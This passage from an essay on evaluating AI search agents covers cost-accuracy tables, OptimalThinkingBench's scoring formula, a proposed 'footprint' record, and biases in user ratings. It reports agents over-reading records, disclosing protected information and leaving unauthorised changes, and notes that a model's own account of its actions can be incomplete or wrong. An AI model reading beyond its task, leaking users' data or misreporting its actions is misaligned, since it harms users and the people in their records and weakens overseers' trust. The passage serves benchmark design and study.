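| Simple text matching, no agent | 3.00 | Almost nothing | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | $18.92 | 69 seconds |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.82 | $4.45 | 116 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.11 | $50.16 | 123 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.22 | $96.03 | 364 seconds |
| Best system for each search, within $1 | 4.23 | $1.00 | 23 seconds |

The last row was calculated after grading, by picking one system for each search to get the highest total accuracy for a dollar. It beats the best agent at about a hundredth of the cost. Picking in hindsight benefits from lucky grades, so a real program would do worse. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most of these searches didn't need an expensive agent.

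Hadad and colleagues also found that agents repeated nearly identical searches after they had enough evidence. When the researchers varied the number of tool calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 could make, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, while the cost kept growing. The model also spent less on complex requests than on simple ones. An average cost per search would not show this difference.

HotelQuEST lets readers decide whether a 0.11-point gain in accuracy justifies paying $96 instead of $50. Tokens Per Correctness, which Xie and colleagues used, combines token use and accuracy into one number, but at least its weights are explicit. Neither helps much in deciding whether to search at all, since HotelQuEST's requests all require some kind of search.

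OptimalThinkingBench does combine both kinds of error in one score, though it measures how much a model thinks, not how much it looks up. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, used 1,460 easy questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a metre, and 610 hard puzzles and competition problems. On an easy question, a right answer earns

1 − (thinking tokens ÷ 1,000)

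and nothing once the model has used 1,000 tokens. On a hard problem, only the answer counts. If E is the score on the easy questions and H the score on the hard ones, the overall score is

F1 = 2 × E × H ÷ (E + H)

which is high only when both parts are high. Of the 33 models in the October 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 71.1%. It used 235 thinking tokens on a typical easy question and solved 65% of the hard problems. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the method is now of more interest than the ranking.

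Claude Sonnet 4's results show how much the comparison depends on the formula. With thinking on, it scored 71.3 on the easy questions and 58.3 on the hard ones. With thinking off, it scored 97.4 and 32.1. Its F1 score is much higher with thinking on (64.2 versus 48.3), but its plain average is 64.8 either way. A developer whose users mostly ask easy questions might reasonably prefer the version without thinking, despite its much lower F1 score.

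Testing both easy and hard questions is still valuable, because testing only one kind can miss a loss on the other. One training method cut a small model's thinking on easy questions by 91% and nearly tripled its score on them, but the model's accuracy on hard problems fell from 23.6% to 14.5%.

### A record of the footprint

Measures of accuracy, time and money leave out most of an investigation's effects on other people and on the user's accounts. A test could also record four of these effects. The table compares two invented investigations of when the meeting with Priya starts.

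| | Calendar only | Calendar, mail and map |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Ten o'clock, correct | Ten o'clock, correct |
| Time and cost | 10 seconds, 3 cents | 25 seconds, 7 cents |
| Records read beyond those needed | None | 14 emails |
| Data sent out | Tomorrow's date, to the calendar | Also a clinic's address, to a map service |
| Access used | Calendar, read-only | Calendar, whole mailbox and web |
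| Changes left behind | None | Three emails marked as read |

The software that runs the tools should keep this record, since it handles every call and result, while the model's own account of what it did may be incomplete or wrong. The record should list the type and source of each item but not copy its contents, so that it doesn't become another store of private data.

*PrivacyPeek*, by Zhang, Han and colleagues, measures over-reading, meaning records read beyond those needed, and allows for more than one minimal route to the answer. It also reports over-reading among completed tasks only, because an agent that refuses every request reads nothing and would otherwise get a perfect score. Over-reading was higher among completed tasks than across all tasks for all ten models.

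An assistant can disclose protected information in a message the user asked for or in the wording of a tool call. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured disclosure in messages, using working email, chat and calendar services. On 389 tasks, five models without safeguards disclosed protected information in an average of 46.8% of their final actions. The study also recorded which protected items reached the model. *ToolMinimize* covers disclosure in tool calls. Its results show that task completion should be measured too, because one rival method reduced exposure slightly more than *ToolMinimize* did but completed only 3% of the tasks.

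Access is harder to put on a scale. Parkinson and colleagues used different counts, which gave different impressions of the same model. Ranking permissions by level can also be misleading. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (the separate functions a program can call) and one that reaches 11. A task may also have several minimal sets of permissions, with no way to say which is smallest. It is better to record the permissions themselves than a score for them.

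SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, also records whether anyone outside the workspace could see an unauthorised change left behind by a run. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes included at least one that outsiders could see. A footprint record should include this information, because the user can usually correct an internal calendar entry but can't take back an email.

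Each of the four parts of the record therefore has at least one test, but none of the tests named here scores all four in the same run. The largest gap is in measuring changes caused by looking, such as a read receipt, because SABench ignores reads and Zhang's time-travel stories penalise harmful reads only in an invented world. A test with a realistic mail server could compare the mailbox before and after each request and check what outside senders could see.

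Adding the four parts into a single footprint score would bring back the problem of choosing weights. Breaches of firm limits, such as opening mail the user has put off limits, don't belong in a sum, so a test should list them separately and compare footprints only among runs that stayed within the limits.

### What user ratings add

Users can report whether an answer was useful and came quickly enough, which logs don't record. They are worse at judging whether the investigation behind it was worthwhile, partly because visible effort impresses them, as it impressed people who watched a travel site search for flights.

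Citations can have a similar effect. *Search Arena* (2025) found that people preferred answers with more citations when judging models that search the web. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as ones that supported the claim (0.27 against 0.29 on the study's scale).

The bias isn't universal. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions preferred more varied citations but fewer in total. They also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. These judges may have read more carefully than casual users do, or the questions may have made weak citations easier to notice.

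A developer can measure the bias by showing two groups of raters the same answer, with a long list of searches beside it for only one group. If that group rates the answer higher, the list caused the difference. Raters could also see the footprint record. They may rate an assistant lower if they know it read 14 emails to find a time that was already in the calendar, especially if they wrote one of those emails.
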